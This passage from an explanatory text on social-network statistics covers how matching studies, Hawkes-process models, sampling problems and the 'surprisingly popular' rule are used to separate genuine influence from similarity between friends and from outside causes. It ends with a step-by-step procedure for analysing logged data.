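Suppose half of a site's users are thrill-seekers, 90% of friendships are between users of the same type, and users don't influence each other. In any week, 20% of thrill-seekers and 2% of other users post about skydiving. A user whose friend posted about skydiving last week still has a 17% chance of doing so this week, compared with 10% for a user whose friend didn't. This is because the friend's post makes it more likely that the friend is a thrill-seeker, and therefore that the user is too. Controlling for the user's own earlier posts would narrow the gap but not close it.

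Some researchers have looked for influence in one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a new fast-food restaurant nearby would affect both alike. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found such an asymmetry. It can arise when people who are named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

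Copying can make personal traits look more important than they are. In one simulation, people repeatedly copied a neighbour's choice between two colours, and neighbours tended to be of the same social type. The colours had nothing to do with type, but after a few hundred steps, type predicted colour. In one run, the association later reversed. Similarly, if an analyst finds that one age group prefers a certain brand, the reason may be only that people of that age copy each other.

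### How much matching removes

An analyst with detailed records can compare people who are alike in everything except what their friends did. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, did this with 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the company launched a mobile service, Yahoo! Go, in 2007.

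In an early comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted the service were about nine times as likely to adopt it as randomly chosen users without such a friend. The ratio fell to about three when the researchers matched each user who had an adopter friend with a user who had none but had been about as likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as demographics, phone use and reading habits.

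For users with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one. The paper describes the overestimates as 300–700%, but an estimate three times the correct size is 200% too high.

Similarity accounted for just over half of the adoptions among users with adopter friends. Aral and colleagues treat the remaining 49.8% as an upper limit on influence, because friends may have seen the same advertisements or shared tastes that Yahoo hadn't recorded. Similarity also explained a good deal of friends' tendency to adopt within two days of each other, a pattern that looks like strong evidence of influence.

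They had no experiment to check the matching against. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, did have one, because Facebook had randomly hidden some posts in which people's friends shared links. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time when they saw a friend's post and 0.019% of the time when Facebook hid it, a ratio of 6.8. The researchers then set the experiment's control group aside and tried to recover this ratio from ordinary records:

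| Method | How many times as likely a user was to share the link |
|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | 6.8 |
| Ordinary records, no adjustment | 28.5 |
| Adjusted for age and gender | about 22 |
| Also adjusted for past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| Adjusted for all available characteristics, including past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |

Age and gender barely reduced the error, while a single measure of closely related past behaviour removed most of it. This is encouraging for analysts who study established habits, but less so for those who study new products such as Yahoo! Go, which nobody has a history of using.

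The ratio of 6.8 doesn't measure imitation alone, because hiding a friend's post may also remove the user's only chance to see the link. To isolate imitation, researchers have to keep exposure the same and randomize only the popularity signal, as Music Lab's first experiment did with its parallel worlds. To do that, they need either the platform's cooperation or their own website.

Without an experiment, an analyst can still ask how strong hidden similarity would have to be to explain the result. Clark's *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) divides the observed ratio by the largest bias that hidden similarity could plausibly cause. If users are 1.6 times as likely to post when a friend has posted, and similarity could inflate that ratio by at most a factor of 1.3, influence accounts for a ratio of at least 1.2. If similarity could inflate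 it by a factor of 1.6, as in the skydiving example, there may be no influence.

Clark applied the method to the 2008 US bank bailout. The House of Representatives rejected the bill, then passed an amended version four days later when 58 members switched from no to yes. Mild hidden similarity between connected legislators could not explain the apparent influence between them, but moderate similarity could. Moderate similarity is plausible because connected legislators often share views and worry about similar voters.

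### Splitting activity into triggers and responses

Some researchers rely on the timing of events instead. In a **Hawkes process**, each event temporarily raises the chance of more events:

**rate of new events = background rate + boosts from earlier events**

The background rate covers events that come from outside, such as views prompted by a news report. The **branching ratio**, *n*, is the average number of further events that each event directly sets off. If *n* is below 1, the average total from one outside trigger is:

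**total events = 1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n)**

With a branching ratio *n* of 0.8, one trigger leads to an average of five events, including itself. The other four are endogenous, meaning that earlier activity set them off. If the background rate is constant, *n* is also the endogenous share of all events. Small errors in *n* matter when it is high, because the average total rises to ten events at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95.

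Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, applied this idea to the daily views of nearly five million YouTube videos. About 90% of the videos had little activity or had views that looked random. The other half a million or so had bursts, which the researchers sorted by the share of a video's views that fell on its busiest day. After the peak, views declined as a power of time, and the exponent differed between groups:

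| Interpretation of the burst | Share of views on the busiest day | Typical exponent | Views ten days after the peak, relative to one day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trigger, little spread | 80% or more | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside trigger, then wide spread | 20–80% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Growth by word of mouth | 20% or less | 0.2 | 63% |

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting, since a video whose views fall quickly will have a larger share of them on its busiest day. Views of the videos with the slowest decline had also grown noticeably before their peak, while views of the others hadn't, which is better evidence for the model.

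However, growth before a peak needn't come from word of mouth. Crane and Sornette illustrate such growth with searches for a Harry Potter film, which climbed before the film's release. Studios advertise most heavily at that time, so advertising may explain some of the increase.

The model can also overestimate how much people influence each other when they are responding to something missing from the data. Luo, Sornette and Lera (2024) estimated in *Quantification of Interdependent Emotion Dynamics in Online Interactions* that emotional messages in the chats of 397 YouTube livestreams depended up to four times as strongly on earlier messages as on the video. But they measured the video's emotional content from its subtitles, so if a silent shot of a crying child upsets every viewer at once, the model may attribute the resulting messages to the viewers' influence on each other.

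Even truly endogenous activity isn't always imitation. A view can move a video up a list where others then find it, and a reply may disagree with the post it answers. *Unraveling the Origin of Social Bursts in Collective Attention* (2019) found that retweets and replies caused most of the short spikes on Twitter during events such as the election of Pope Francis. Each of these tweets responded to an earlier one, but news from the Vatican may have prompted many people to look for something to retweet.

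### Shifting baselines and missing posts

Suppose ten people an hour post at night and 1,000 an hour post during the day, all independently. A model with a constant background rate can account for the daytime cluster only by treating some posts as triggered by others. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, fitted such a model to independent events whose rate changed over time. They estimated a branching ratio (the average number of events each event directly triggers) close to 1, although the true value was 0.

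Short records cause the opposite error, because the model counts an event as coming from outside if the event that triggered it happened before the record began.

Missing posts can also make activity look less endogenous. In 2020, Twitter's free data stream delivered at most 50 tweets a second. Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, collected tweets containing keywords associated with bullying, once through a single connection and once through eight, which together captured nearly all of them. The single connection captured 53% of the tweets. The fuller set contained 99,952 cascades with at least 50 retweets, while the smaller one contained 29,577, all with retweets missing.

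The median gap between retweets rose from 23 seconds to 106 in the sampled data, so a model fitted to that data could badly underestimate how quickly people responded. Wu and colleagues could use the average sampling rate to estimate the number of missing users and hashtags to within 0.5%. But this doesn't identify which retweets are missing from a cascade, and the rate varied from 41% to 78% over the day.

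Even a complete list of reposts doesn't show who passed an item to whom. Platforms such as Twitter and Bluesky typically credit every repost to the original poster, although many people first see the item in someone else's repost. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024), DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues reconstructed likely paths by assuming that people tend to repost from accounts that have many followers or have reposted the item recently.

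Reconstructing the cascades greatly changed which accounts looked influential. Influence rankings from the raw and reconstructed data had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter and 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky. For Twitter cascades of more than about 100 accounts, different reconstructions of the same cascade typically shared less than a fifth of their links. Nobody knows the true paths, so these figures measure how much the results depend on the analyst's assumptions.

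### Hiding or delaying the count

A website can keep early judgements independent, as Banerjee suggested. In the app example, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25% to about 7% if the first 11 people chose without seeing each other's choices.

Those 11 people would lose a little guidance. On average, they would make about 0.5 more wrong choices in total than if they had seen the earlier choices. The loss is small because choices in a cascade carry so little information. It would be larger on a site where the first users were experts and the rest were not.

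Experiments on hiding other people's responses have had mixed results. In Frey and van de Rijt's sessions, hiding earlier answers made majorities more accurate on easier questions but made individuals less accurate on average. In Chan and colleagues' test, hiding the counts made no significant difference. Neither experiment tested how long a live site should wait before showing its counts.

The site would also need to shuffle the items during the delay, so that early votes don't affect which items people see. Analysts can then use the votes from that period as a baseline for later votes, although the first people to vote may be unusually keen.

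### Asking what other people will say

Hiding the counts can't correct a mistake that many people make independently. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017 to try to correct such mistakes. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

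Suppose 60% of people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and 40% correctly say Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who say Canberra know that the mistake is common, and expect 70% to say Sydney. The average prediction is:

**predicted share for Sydney = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%**

Only 60% of people answer Sydney, while 40% answer Canberra, compared with the 18% predicted. Canberra is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it even though most people get the answer wrong.

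The rule relies on informed people knowing that others are misinformed. If those who say Canberra think everyone learns the capital at school, they might expect only 10% to say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney then falls to 58%. Since 60% actually say Sydney, it is surprisingly popular, and the rule picks the wrong answer. The rule can also fail when hardly anyone knows the answer, and it can't settle matters of taste.

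People who can see a running tally may simply repeat it as their prediction, which would remove the difference the rule depends on. An analyst also can't apply the rule to old votes, because the site never asked voters what they thought others would say.

### A procedure for logged data

An analyst who has only logs can still rule out some explanations and put limits on others:

1. **Remove obvious repetition.** Count each user once, and use copy detection to group posts that share a source.
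2. **List outside causes.** Mark news stories, advertisements, changes to the site and the normal daily cycle. Any timing model should let its background rate change with them.
3. **Work out what people could have seen.** Weight clicks by exposure where possible. Then look at users whose friends acted but who were offline until after they had made their own choice. If they match their friends as closely as other users do, copying probably isn't the main reason.
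4. **Match on related past behaviour.** To study who shares a news story, compare users who used to share links from the same newspaper equally often. Use behaviour from before the friend acted, since influence may have changed what came later.
5. **Test the assumptions.** Delete some of the posts at random, try several ways of reconstructing who reposted from whom, and calculate how much hidden similarity would explain the result. Drop any conclusion that depends on one arbitrary choice.
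6. **Report a range.** If a post has 1,000 upvotes and the average correlation between voters' errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.01, the score is worth between about 500 and 91 independent votes.
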